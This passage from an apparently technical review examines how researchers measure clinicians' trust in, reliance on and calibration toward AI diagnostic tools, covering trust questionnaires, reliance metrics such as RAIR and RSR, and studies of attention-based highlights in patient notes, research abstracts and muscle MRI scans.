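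The published scales make it harder to compare trust with accuracy because their scores are not percentages. No one knows how accurate a tool must be to justify a score of 5 on Jian's scale. One item on Hoffman's trust scale is, in effect, a statement that the tool is always right. A doctor who knows that the tool is right for 80 patients in 100 should disagree, and this accurate answer will lower the doctor's trust score. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that total trust is adequate only if a model is 100 percent accurate.

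Researchers can avoid the problem of units by varying the tool's accuracy between groups, as McGrath and colleagues did in their descriptions, and checking whether trust scores rise and fall with it. To measure calibration case by case, they can collect a rating after each piece of advice and separate the ratings for correct and wrong advice. For example, clinicians might rate their trust at 3.5 out of 5 whether the advice is correct or wrong, when 80 percent of it is correct. One heatmap might raise the rating to 4.0 for all advice. Another might raise it to 4.25 for correct advice and lower it to 3.0 for wrong advice. The average would be 4.0 with either heatmap, but only the second would have helped clinicians tell correct advice from wrong.

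Trust ratings can fall while decisions improve. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found better accuracy, but participants rated their trust at 4.62 when the AI showed how much each feature contributed, compared with 4.95 for the Centor score, a simple clinical checklist. The explanation itself may not have lowered trust, because ratings for the three AI displays did not differ significantly. A researcher who had collected only the trust ratings might have concluded that the AI was worse than the checklist.

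### How the ratings go wrong

Jian's scale has a scoring problem even in its original form. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that performed well or badly. Participants' answers did not fit a single dimension from distrust to trust. A model that treated trust and distrust as separate factors, correlated at −0.70, fit better but still missed one of the usual criteria for a good fit.

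The difference matters for a tool that is good but fallible. A doctor who finds the tool dependable but stays wary of it might average 6 on the trust items and 5 on the distrust items. A doctor with milder feelings might average 4 and 2.2. The standard formula gives both doctors 4.75, though the first attitude is arguably the one hospitals should want. Another item asks whether the user is familiar with the system, so a clinician who has used a tool long enough to learn its faults gets a higher trust score because of that experience.

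Researchers often change the questions as well. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items of validated scales, usually without checking that the new version still works. Some altered scales keep little of the original. Rong and colleagues used five items, three of which closely resemble items in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on ease of use. Those three are about needing to learn a lot first, feeling confident using the model and wanting to use it in future. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, an experiment on symptom checkers for the public, built its trust scale from Hoffman's satisfaction scale, with three questions each on faith, reliance, satisfaction and comprehension. An explanation that is merely easier to understand will raise the "trust" score on a scale like this.

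Participants can often guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Brown and colleagues' study was open to this because it asked people 15 times whether the explanation they had just seen had increased their trust. It would be safer to ask for a trust rating with and without the explanation and then compare the two. Brown and colleagues caution that self-reports may not match objective measures.

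Samples are also small, with a median of 10 clinicians across the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports average ratings between 3.60 and 4.60 out of 5 for its SHAP explanations from five clinicians at one institution, and warns against treating them as evidence of clinical benefit. With five people, a one-point change in one person's answer moves the average by 0.2. A study that recruits mostly junior staff may also get higher ratings for the same tool. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, less expert clinicians found the tool more helpful even without explanations (r = −0.48 between expertise and helpfulness), and adding explanations did not significantly change trust or satisfaction.

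The most serious problem for measuring calibration arises when the AI is always right. Brown and colleagues built all five of their cases to look high-risk, had an expert clinician confirm that they did, and told participants that the model had rated them high-risk. More trust was therefore always appropriate, so the study could not have detected whether an explanation also made people trust wrong advice. Ud Din and colleagues found that only six of 51 imaging studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong.

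### What interviews add

Interviews can capture the reasons for a clinician's trust that a score out of 5 leaves out. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They discussed a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the three factors that contributed most to the warning. For each of two patients, they saw two conflicting lists, each produced by a different explanation method. For the first patient, the top factor on one list was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while the other list left it out. For the second patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

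The disagreement did not bother most of the clinicians, as long as the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and weigh the explanation with everything else they knew. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, because it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong. But three clinicians warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said that information out of context was "sufficient to make me less certain".

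Twelve clinicians also linked trust to how well the tool matched their own thinking. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians made similar comments about SHAP charts, and one approved of a chart because its top factor matched what the clinician would have guessed. These comments suggest that a high trust rating may partly reflect how plausible an explanation seems, which on chest X-rays was a poor guide to whether the model was right.

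Rahman also concludes that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians have seen it perform well. This is plausible, and 11 of the 14 clinicians said that trust grows with repeated use and good results. But they were predicting this after seeing a desktop prototype, and none reported using an AI-driven tool at work. The researchers also chose only patients for whom the alert was correct, to see whether a flawed explanation would make clinicians dismiss a good prediction. The clinicians' tolerance was therefore reasonable in both cases. If one of the alerts had been false, the mismatch between the lists might have been a useful warning, and clinicians who ignored it would have missed that warning.

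## Measuring reliance and calibration from clinicians' decisions

The intensive care clinicians who said conflicting explanations didn't bother them were predicting their own behaviour. Researchers test such predictions by giving clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong and recording what they decide. The results are harder to dismiss than questionnaire scores, but they depend on which decisions the researchers count and who decided which answers were correct.

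### First answer, advice, final answer

The usual experiment comes from research on human advice, in which a "judge" makes the decision and an "advisor" can only suggest one. It has four steps:

1. The clinician studies a case and answers alone.
2. The AI's advice appears, with or without an explanation.
3. The clinician keeps the first answer or changes it.
4. The researchers compare both answers, and the advice, with a reference diagnosis.

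Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer showing the case and the advice together, because many real decisions work that way and because people may cling to an answer they have just given. However, researchers then can't tell what the clinician would have answered without the tool.

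Researchers can only measure over-reliance when some of the advice is wrong. A good model makes few mistakes, so they often select cases to include enough of them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 online participants to spot fake hotel reviews. Their model was 86 percent accurate, but they chose 16 reviews of which it got only half right. This gave them many chances to observe over-reliance, but it also made the advice much less accurate than the model's usual advice, and participants who noticed were right to trust it less.

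Researchers then summarise the decisions with one or more of these measures:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the advice / all final answers |
| Switch rate | answers changed to match the advice / cases where the first answer and the advice differed |
| Weight of advice | (final − initial) / (advice − initial) |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice |
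| Under-reliance rate | correct advice rejected / all correct advice |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to correct advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice correct |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | correct first answers kept / cases where the first answer was correct and the advice wrong |

Papers don't always use the names in the table the same way. For example, *Knowing About Knowing* calculates the switch rate as a share of initial disagreements, as above, while Raees and Papangelis describe it as a share of all decisions. Response times and gaze recordings can add detail, but neither shows whether a clinician took good advice and refused bad advice.

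Weight of advice suits answers on a scale, such as a risk or a dose. If a doctor estimates a patient's risk at 40 percent, sees an AI estimate of 80 percent and moves to 60 percent, the weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. The weight is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it can be extreme when the two are close. For example, a doctor who starts at 78, sees 80 and settles on 70 gets a weight of −4. The formula also leaves out the reference diagnosis, so a doctor who adopts very bad advice still gets a weight of 1.

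### More acceptance, same accuracy

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Clinicians who see only its answer accept 70 percent of the correct advice and 30 percent of the wrong advice. Clinicians who also see an explanation accept 80 percent of the correct advice and 70 percent of the wrong advice. Because the question has only two answers, a clinician who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer.

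| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 6 | 14 |
| All advice accepted, out of 100 | 62 | 78 |
| Right final answers | 56 + 14 = 70 | 64 + 6 = 70 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 40 points | 10 points |

The explanation had two effects on accuracy that cancelled out. It made clinicians more willing to accept advice, which helps when most advice is right, but much worse at telling good advice from bad. A researcher who reported only accuracy would therefore find no effect. Reporting only agreement would show an increase of 16 cases, which the researcher might call trust.

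Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula that separates the two. If a tool is right in a share p of cases, and a clinician accepts a share A of its advice without any idea which advice is good, the expected accuracy is

A·p + (1 − A)·(1 − p)

Clinicians without the explanation accepted 62 percent of the tool's advice. If they had chosen which advice to accept at random, they would have been right for 57.2 patients in 100. They were right for 70, so telling good advice from bad added 12.8. Clinicians with the explanation accepted 78 percent, which would give 66.8 right answers at random, so telling good advice from bad added only 3.2. The rest of their score came from agreeing with a good tool. On the portable bedside X-rays described earlier, the tool was right for only 40 patients in 100. If each group accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the first group would still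 be right for 70 of those patients and the second for only 50.

Real results can be hard to distinguish from this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations had no detectable effect on how often people overrode wrong advice, but the 95 percent interval was wide, ranging from a 31 percent fall in the odds of overriding it to a 20 percent rise.

The example also shows why "over-reliance" is hard to define. The clinicians seem to rely on the tool too much, because they accept 14 of its 20 wrong answers, but also too little, because accepting every answer would have made them right 80 times, ten more than they were. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition because of such contradictions. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the same first answer and the same advice,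 and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.

Suppose the AI alone scores 80, clinicians alone score less, and the ideal decision-maker scores 90, so teamwork can add at most 10 points. Clinicians using the AI score 82. The ideal decision-maker would score 87 if forced to side with the AI as often as the clinicians do when they disagree with it. Guo and colleagues would calculate the reliance loss, which comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom, as (90 − 87) / 10 = 0.3. The discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases, is (87 − 82) / 10 = 0.5, and this is the loss that highlights are meant to reduce.

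### What the first answer adds

A radiologist who reports pneumonia after an AI has flagged it may have relied on the AI or may have seen the pneumonia unaided. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement doesn't show which happened. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude every case in which the person's first answer already matches the AI's advice. RAIR and RSR cover the remaining cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right.

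The two ratios are easy to misread separately. A clinician who switches to the AI's answer in a random 20 percent of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 20 percent and an RSR of about 80 percent. The RSR is high only because the clinician rarely switches, but it could be mistaken for sound judgement. The two ratios add up to 100 percent whenever switching is unrelated to whether the advice is right, so only a sum above 100 percent is a sign that the clinician can tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

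Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment is a good test of this. Half the participants saw only the AI's classification of each hotel review as fake or genuine. The others also saw coloured highlights on the words that had pushed the model towards either label. The researchers computed these highlights with LIME, not from attention weights.

| | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 101.5% |
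| Verdict with word highlights | 38.9% | 69.5% | 108.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR of 71.9 percent as a sign that people without highlights could recognise wrong advice. That seems too generous. These people kept 71.9 percent of their correct first answers when the AI was wrong, but they also kept 70.4 percent of their wrong first answers when the AI was right, so mostly they just didn't switch. The group with highlights did a little better, with a borderline significant rise in RAIR (p = 0.05). The fall in RSR was not significant, which the researchers offer as evidence that highlights did more than increase agreement. The figures support this, but only weakly.

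Other explanations have improved one ratio but worsened the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations containing examples took more good advice (a higher RAIR) than those who saw which features mattered, but also more bad advice (a lower RSR) than those who saw no explanation. The clinicians in the pneumonia example showed a similar pattern.

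### Dermatologists who rarely changed their minds

Küper applied these measures to 223 dermatologists, one of the larger groups of specialists in this field. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's answer on a second slider and could revise their own. The AI was wrong about five images, and participants knew from the start that it was about 80 percent accurate. The screen showed no heatmap or other explanation, so the results describe how dermatologists respond to the AI's answer alone.

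| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Correct | 3 |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | 139 |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | 487 |
| Correct | Correct | Wrong | 6 |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | 2,847 |

In 1,384 decisions, the dermatologists' initial answer was wrong and the AI's was right. They switched to the correct answer in 139 of these, a RAIR of 10.04 percent. In another 569 decisions, their initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and they kept the correct answer in 487, an RSR of 85.6 percent. Their accuracy rose by 1 percentage point, from about 64 to 65 percent. It would have been 79 percent if they had copied the AI every time.

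The high RSR and low RAIR both reflect how rarely the dermatologists changed their answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they gave up 14.4 percent of their correct answers and 10.0 percent of their wrong ones, so they were no more likely to follow good advice than bad. The two measures add up to only 95.6 percent, whereas a sum above 100 percent would mean that the dermatologists switched more often when the AI was right.

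Küper nevertheless found that the weight of advice was higher for correct advice than for wrong advice. The difference was significant but small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. Part of the conflict may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct only at 40 or below for a benign lesion and at 61 or above for a malignant one, so anything in between was always wrong. For example, if a dermatologist rates a benign lesion at 90 and moves to 55 after seeing the AI's 20, the weight of advice is 0.5, but in the table the answer counts as wrong both before and after the advice. If another dermatologist moves from 35 to 45 after wrong advice, a correct answer becomes a wrong one. RAIR therefore misses some large moves toward the correct answer, and some small moves away from it lower RSR.

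The same table shows why it matters to record clinicians' first answers. The dermatologists ended up wrong in 625 of the 1,115 decisions where the AI was wrong, but in 543 of those 625 they had been wrong before they saw the advice. A study without first answers might have reported an over-reliance rate of 56 percent and concluded that dermatologists are gullible.

Küper measured trust with a five-item questionnaire. Dermatologists who trusted the tool more took more of its good advice (a higher RAIR) and more of its bad advice (a lower RSR). The effects were modest. The paper reports that trust explained 24 and 21 percent of the variation in the two ratios, but its test statistics imply about 6 and 4 percent, so the published figures are probably unsquared correlations. More experienced dermatologists showed the opposite pattern, with a lower RAIR and a higher RSR. Their accuracy improved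 very little, about as much as that of colleagues with five years' experience or less.

Some doctors readily accept correct advice from an AI. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority voting of doctors improves appropriateness of AI reliance in pathology*, asked 32 pathology professionals, from medical students to specialists, to find dividing cells in images of brain tumours. Among the 25 whose reliance they could analyse, the average RAIR was 77.9 percent and the average RSR was 73.5 percent, a sum of 151 percent. The AI was very accurate, which may have made its advice easier to accept.

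The RAIR may also be too high because participants gave their first answers in a separate session at least three months earlier. They had no fresh answer to defend, and people's readings vary from one session to the next. A pathologist who missed a cell in the first session and noticed it in the second would count as having relied correctly on the AI, even if the AI's marking had no influence. The same variation could make the RSR too low. Participants could open a saliency map and other explanations on request, but they did so for only 14.5 percent of the AI's recommendations, so the study provides little evidence about saliency maps.

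### When behaviour and stated trust disagree

Trust and reliance may differ, so an explanation could change one without changing the other. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, measured both in 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each estimated the chance that a patient would soon have a heart attack, saw the AI's prediction and estimated again. They did this for two similar patients, once with the prediction alone and once with an explanation added.

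The screen showed the patient's past diagnoses as rows of dots. In the version with an explanation, blue dots marked the diagnoses that had influenced the model, yellow dots marked missing diagnoses that would have changed its prediction, and a short text summarized this. The explanation looked much like an attention display, but the method removes parts of the record and measures how the prediction changes.

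The median weight of advice was 0 with the prediction alone and 0.31 with the explanation (p = 0.002). The AI's answer was always 100 percent, so a nurse who started at 40 percent and gave the advice a weight of 0.31 would move 31 percent of the way toward it, to about 59 percent. Trust measured by questionnaire did not differ detectably between the two versions (p = 0.88), and neither did the change in participants' confidence after the advice. Many participants were unhappy with the explanation, and one doctor complained that it made the decision "a lengthy and arduous process".

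Panigutti and colleagues call the weight of advice an implicit measure of trust and conclude that people implicitly trusted the explained version more. It seems simpler to say that the explanation changed what people did but not what they thought of the tool, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect. The explanation also drew attention to particular diagnoses in the patient's history, which a nurse could find alarming without trusting the AI more.

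The experiment could not show whether this effect was good, because the AI was right about every patient, as in Brown and colleagues' study. The explanation might also have made wrong advice more persuasive. Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and name wrong advice as a subject for later work.

### Confidence and accuracy

The same experiments can measure confidence calibration if clinicians say how sure they are of each answer. Researchers summarise the match between confidence and accuracy in three main ways.

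The simplest calibration measure is the over–under index, which is average confidence minus average accuracy. It runs from −1 (complete underconfidence) to +1 (complete overconfidence). *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* uses it with confidence ratings from 0 to 10. This is a small problem because a student who marks 7 may not mean a 70 percent chance of being right.

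Calibration error is stricter. The researcher sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group b, ignores its sign and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The third is the correlation between confidence and correctness across cases, which shows whether clinicians are surer when they are right. Three imaginary doctors, each with 100 diagnoses of which 75 are correct, show how the measures can part company:

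| | 50 surer diagnoses | 50 less sure diagnoses | Over–under index | Calibration error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 90% sure, 45 right | 60% sure, 30 right | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Doctor B | 100% sure, 45 right | 70% sure, 30 right | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Doctor C | 90% sure, 40 right | 60% sure, 35 right | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

A persuasive heatmap could turn Doctor A into Doctor B by adding 10 points of confidence to every diagnosis without correcting any. The correlation would stay the same. Doctor C is overconfident about half the cases and underconfident about the rest, and these errors cancel out in the over–under index.

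Changes like Doctor B's may be common. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They changed their confidence in 19.2 percent of readings, usually upwards, but changed the standard risk category (BI-RADS) in only 9.7 percent. A measure that counts only switched categories would miss many of these changes in confidence. However, no residents reread the images without AI, so some of the increase in confidence may have come from the second look alone.

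Researchers can check trust calibration by asking clinicians how often the tool is right and comparing their answers with its record. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who had received help calibrating their trust still overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30 percent. They diagnosed no more accurately than physicians who had received no such help.

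### Who decides what was right

Every measure in this section except agreement, switching and weight of advice depends on a judgment of which answers were correct. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much that judgment matters by scoring the same decisions twice. In their study, 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, so the results apply to the measures but not to clinicians. In one of two sessions, the students gave a first answer, saw the AI's prediction with a confidence score and a Grad-CAM heatmap, and answered again.

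The first scoring used the labels from the public database that had supplied the images. For the second, a radiologist and two residents graded the X-rays afresh, without seeing the old labels, and settled their differences in a meeting. They put 23 of the 50 images in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. The main analysis left these out, and measured over-reliance fell by half:

| Images and labels | Wrong AI predictions | Over-reliance, as a share of all decisions | Share of wrong advice accepted |
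|---|---|---|---|
| All 50, database labels | 15 | 15.6% | 52% |
| 27 clear images, database labels | 7 | 11.4% | 44% |
| 27 clear images, panel's labels | 6 | 7.8% | 35% |

The students' decisions were the same throughout. Leaving out the doubtful images accounts for slightly more than half of the fall, and relabeling five of the remaining images accounts for the rest. Baltay and colleagues divided by all decisions, so their rate also drops when the AI has fewer errors to accept. The last column, calculated from their counts, divides only by the decisions where the AI's advice was wrong and shows a smaller decline.

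The AI's benefit was also smaller when answers were scored against the panel's labels. Against the database labels, accuracy was 60.4 percent without AI and 65.3 percent with it. Against the panel's labels, it was 78.4 percent without AI and 80.8 percent with it, and the difference was no longer significant in the main statistical test. Most of the original gain had come from the doubtful images. The AI had been trained on other X-rays from the same database, so on images that experts could not classify, its advice moved students towards the database's labels, which the original scoring counted as correct.

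This does not establish that 7.8 percent is the true figure. If the doubtful knees count as healthy, over-reliance is 13.9 percent of all decisions, and if they count as diseased, it is 20.9 percent. The panel's members also agreed poorly before their meeting, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full grading scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gu and colleagues' reference answers were better supported, because the doctors who set them could consult an antibody stain that marks dividing cells, while the knee grades were based only on the readers' judgement.

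## Attention highlights in patient notes, research abstracts and muscle MRI

Researchers have rarely recorded what clinicians decide after seeing true attention weights, and have mostly asked for their opinions instead. In three studies from 2025, medical professionals gave poor ratings to attention-based displays, which marked words in intensive care notes, words in research abstracts and areas on muscle MRI scans. Poor ratings don't show whether a display helps or harms judgement, and in the MRI study the model behind the displays was correct about 95 percent of the time.

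### Shaded words in intensive care notes

Hou and Wang surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States, 78 percent of them nurses, about the shaded admission notes described earlier, which come with a prediction of whether the patient will die in hospital. The model is a transformer for clinical text called UmlsBERT. The software shades the note in four steps:

1. It splits the note into pieces, some shorter than a word, and adds a summary piece that the model uses to make its prediction.
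2. It reads off the attention weights that link the summary piece to the other pieces.
3. It joins the pieces back into whole words.
4. It shades the 30 percent of words with the largest weights.

The 32 clinicians compared this display with three other explanations of the same model: examples of similar past patients, a short rationale written by a language model, and LIME, which also scores individual words. None ranked attention first, and 21 complained that it marked irrelevant words such as "of" and "with".

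The 30 percent rule probably explains some of these complaints, because it makes the software shade 120 words of a 400-word note even when only 60 are relevant to the patient's survival. Others may arise because a transformer blends words internally.

A developer could easily hide the common words. The highlights would then look more plausible without being more faithful, and the model would make the same errors. Clinicians would also lose a useful hint that the weights are hard to interpret, and they might find wrong predictions more convincing.

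Showing whole phrases is another option, and researchers tried it earlier with billing codes. Mullenbach and colleagues took the four-word window with the most attention, added five words on either side, and asked a physician whether the passage explained the code. They did this for 100 codes and compared attention with three other ways of choosing a passage:

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
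|---|---|---|
| Attention | 46 | 22 |
| Matching words in the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Similar network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Attention did no better than simple word matching, although the comparison slightly favored word matching by leaving out codes for which it found nothing. In a later study, *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2022), six professional coders and two people without coding experience rated passages of the same length. Passages chosen by attention were better than those chosen by simple linear models trained to imitate the network. The attention passages were useful to the professional coders but not to the other two.

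Phrases work well as explanations for billing codes because a note often names the disease or procedure. A patient's risk of dying depends on many findings, so a single phrase would probably explain much less of Hou and Wang's mortality predictions.

### Three ways to draw the same weights

The complaints about "of" and "with" concern which words the display marked. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, also tested how to mark them. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research abstracts by study type, such as randomised trial or systematic review. They worked in Epistemonikos, a database physicians use to find medical evidence. The experts had to choose a label with a model's suggestion on the screen, though the task didn't involve advice about a patient.

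The model, a transformer called XLNet, was very accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.97 on 18,854 test documents. The display showed the attention weights from the model's last layer, averaged across its heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel. Averaging can hide a strong signal. If one of twelve heads gives "randomised" a weight of 0.60 and the others give it 0.02, the average is only 0.07.

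The experts saw the abstract as plain text or with one of three displays: a shaded background, brighter and darker lettering, or a bar under each word. After each abstract, they separately rated how helpful the highlighted words and the model's stated probability had been, from 1 to 5.

The highlighted words got low ratings. In the comparisons the paper reports, average ratings ranged from 2.09 to 2.58 for shaded backgrounds, from 2.03 to 2.34 for lettering and from 1.57 to 1.75 for bars, depending on the type of study. The probability's average rating was above 4 for every type of study, and the choice of display made no detectable difference to that rating.

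The result for bars surprised the researchers because people generally read values more accurately from lengths than from colours. But an expert sorting abstracts has little need for the exact weight of each word, and a row of bars under every line clutters the text.

The experts also filled in a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. Lower scores are better except for performance, which is how well the experts felt they had done:

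| Display | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 61.6 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Shaded background | 37.2 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 55.3 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
| Lettering | 49.1 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

Shaded backgrounds seem to have made the work less demanding than plain text, but the experts felt they performed best and were least frustrated without highlights. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that the experts were simply used to plain text. I would not make much of these numbers, because they come from five people and the standard deviations are mostly between 15 and 30 points. If each average is based on five scores, its standard error is around 12 points for mental demand, which is more than the 9-point advantage of shaded backgrounds.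 The helpfulness ratings have a similar weakness because they all came from the same five people.

The experts' preference for the probability makes sense because it tells them directly how likely the label is to be right, and on chest X-rays the model's confidence separated correct from wrong findings better than the heatmap did. But high ratings don't prove that the experts used the probability well. With a model this accurate, the probability could earn high ratings just by confirming labels the experts already thought were right.

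If the 1,000 abstracts resembled the test documents, the model got about 30 of them wrong, or six per expert. Carvallo and colleagues don't report how often the experts caught these errors, or whether they caught more of them with highlights. They could have checked, because the software recorded the experts' own labels.

Attention displays got better ratings in a study of patients with rare diseases. In *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*, Zhao, Hu and Fang (2026) asked twelve rehabilitation specialists to rate 100 displays from a model that predicts a patient's risk during rehabilitation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the displays averaged 4.01 for consistency with medical knowledge, 3.82 for clinical relevance and 3.54 for actionability. They averaged 2.31 for potential to mislead, where lower is better.

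The example that Zhao and colleagues describe shows weights for whole kinds of data, such as vital signs or clinical notes, week by week. Because it doesn't weight individual words, it can't highlight irrelevant ones such as "of" or "with". It can also easily seem plausible, because a heavy weight on vital signs soon after an acute illness would look reasonable for almost any patient.

The model put 86.7 percent of patients in the right risk category, so some of the 100 displays probably accompanied wrong predictions, but the paper doesn't compare the ratings of those displays with the rest. It does report that the model's uncertainty averaged 0.71 for wrong predictions and 0.42 for correct ones. As with the research abstracts, stating the uncertainty plainly may be more useful for spotting errors than showing the attention weights.

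### An attention gate for muscle scans

Distal myopathies are genetic muscle diseases. Affected muscle looks unusually bright on MRI because of fat or fluid. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 1,371 images, 584 showing the disease and 787 healthy.

The network has two branches. One summarises the whole image, and the other describes small areas in a grid of 14 by 14 cells. An attention gate combines them. For each cell i, it takes the local features x_i and the features g from the whole-image branch, and computes a score:

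q_i = ψ · ReLU(W_x x_i + W_g g + b) + c

The network learns ψ, W_x, W_g, b and c during training. It turns the score into a weight a_i between 0 and 1 and multiplies the cell's features by it. With a sigmoid function, for example, a cell with a score of 2 gets a weight of 0.88 and one with a score of −2 gets 0.12, so the network keeps most of the first cell's features and little of the second's. The heatmap shows the features after this multiplication, so it depends on both the true attention weights and the features themselves.

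The heatmap also leaves out part of the calculation. The final layer receives both the gated features and the ungated features from both branches, so the network can still use an area that the gate has suppressed. The whole-image branch alone was 93.6 percent accurate, compared with 94.8 percent for the full network, so most of the accuracy was evidently achievable without the gate.

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues first compared the heatmaps with outlines of the diseased areas. They had outlines for only five of the muscle images, all drawn by a senior radiologist, and used two scores:

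- **Relevance mass accuracy** is the share of the map's total heat that falls inside the outline.
- **Relevance rank accuracy** considers only the hottest pixels. If the outline contains 1,000 pixels, it is the share of the 1,000 hottest pixels that lie inside.

| Map | Heat inside the outline | Hottest pixels inside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 21% |
| 2 | 16% | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 43% |
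| 4 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 80% | 81% |
| Average | 30% | 39% |

The fifth map accounts for much of the average. Without it, the figures would be 17 and 28 percent. These percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing the size of each outline, because heat spread evenly across the image would score the same percentage as the share of the image inside the outline. On a public set of breast ultrasound images, where every image had an outline, the same method averaged 11 and 15 percent.

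Low overlap is common in newer models too. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, using chest X-rays that radiologists had marked. No explanation method for these models put more than 22 percent of the heat inside the radiologists' outlines. In one model, the correct box contained 3.7 percent of the attention, less than the 5.2 percent in a randomly placed box far from it.

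Seven radiologists then outlined the diseased areas on the same five muscle images. The heatmaps had higher rank scores than five of the radiologists, which the researchers take as a sign that attention can pick out the most important pixels better than most radiologists. This is doubtful because a hand-drawn outline doesn't rank the pixels inside it. One radiologist's outlines lay 97 percent inside the senior radiologist's, but their rank score was only 25 percent, probably because they were small. A heatmap can't lose points this way because it ranks every pixel in the image.

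The second test, a deletion test, works like patch flipping in pathology, except that the researchers blurred a tenth of the image at a time instead of removing patches. The score can range from −1 to 1, and a random map should again score about 0.

The gated heatmaps scored 0.002 on the muscle scans and 0.081 on the ultrasound images. Scores for individual muscle scans ranged from about −0.8 to 0.7, so blurring the hottest areas sometimes had a large effect, but on average it had no more effect than blurring the coldest ones.

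This could mean that the heatmaps don't show what the model used. The test may also be weak, because a bright muscle is still bright after blurring. None of the ten explanation methods the researchers tried did better on the muscle scans, which makes a weak test more likely. Either way, the result is no reason for a radiologist to treat the heatmaps as faithful.

### Whether the radiologists were right to distrust the model

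The seven radiologists had one to nine years of experience, and all had used AI tools before. A few found individual maps "fairly useful", but most said the maps were too broad, missed diseased areas or highlighted the wrong ones. On questions adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, none agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. When asked about trust, five chose "I distrust the model" and two said they tended to distrust it.

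It isn't clear whether they distrusted the model or its heatmaps. The answer options refer to the model, but the researchers describe the question as measuring trust in the model's "interpretability", meaning the heatmaps. Distrust of the heatmaps was justified, given the overlap scores and the deletion test.

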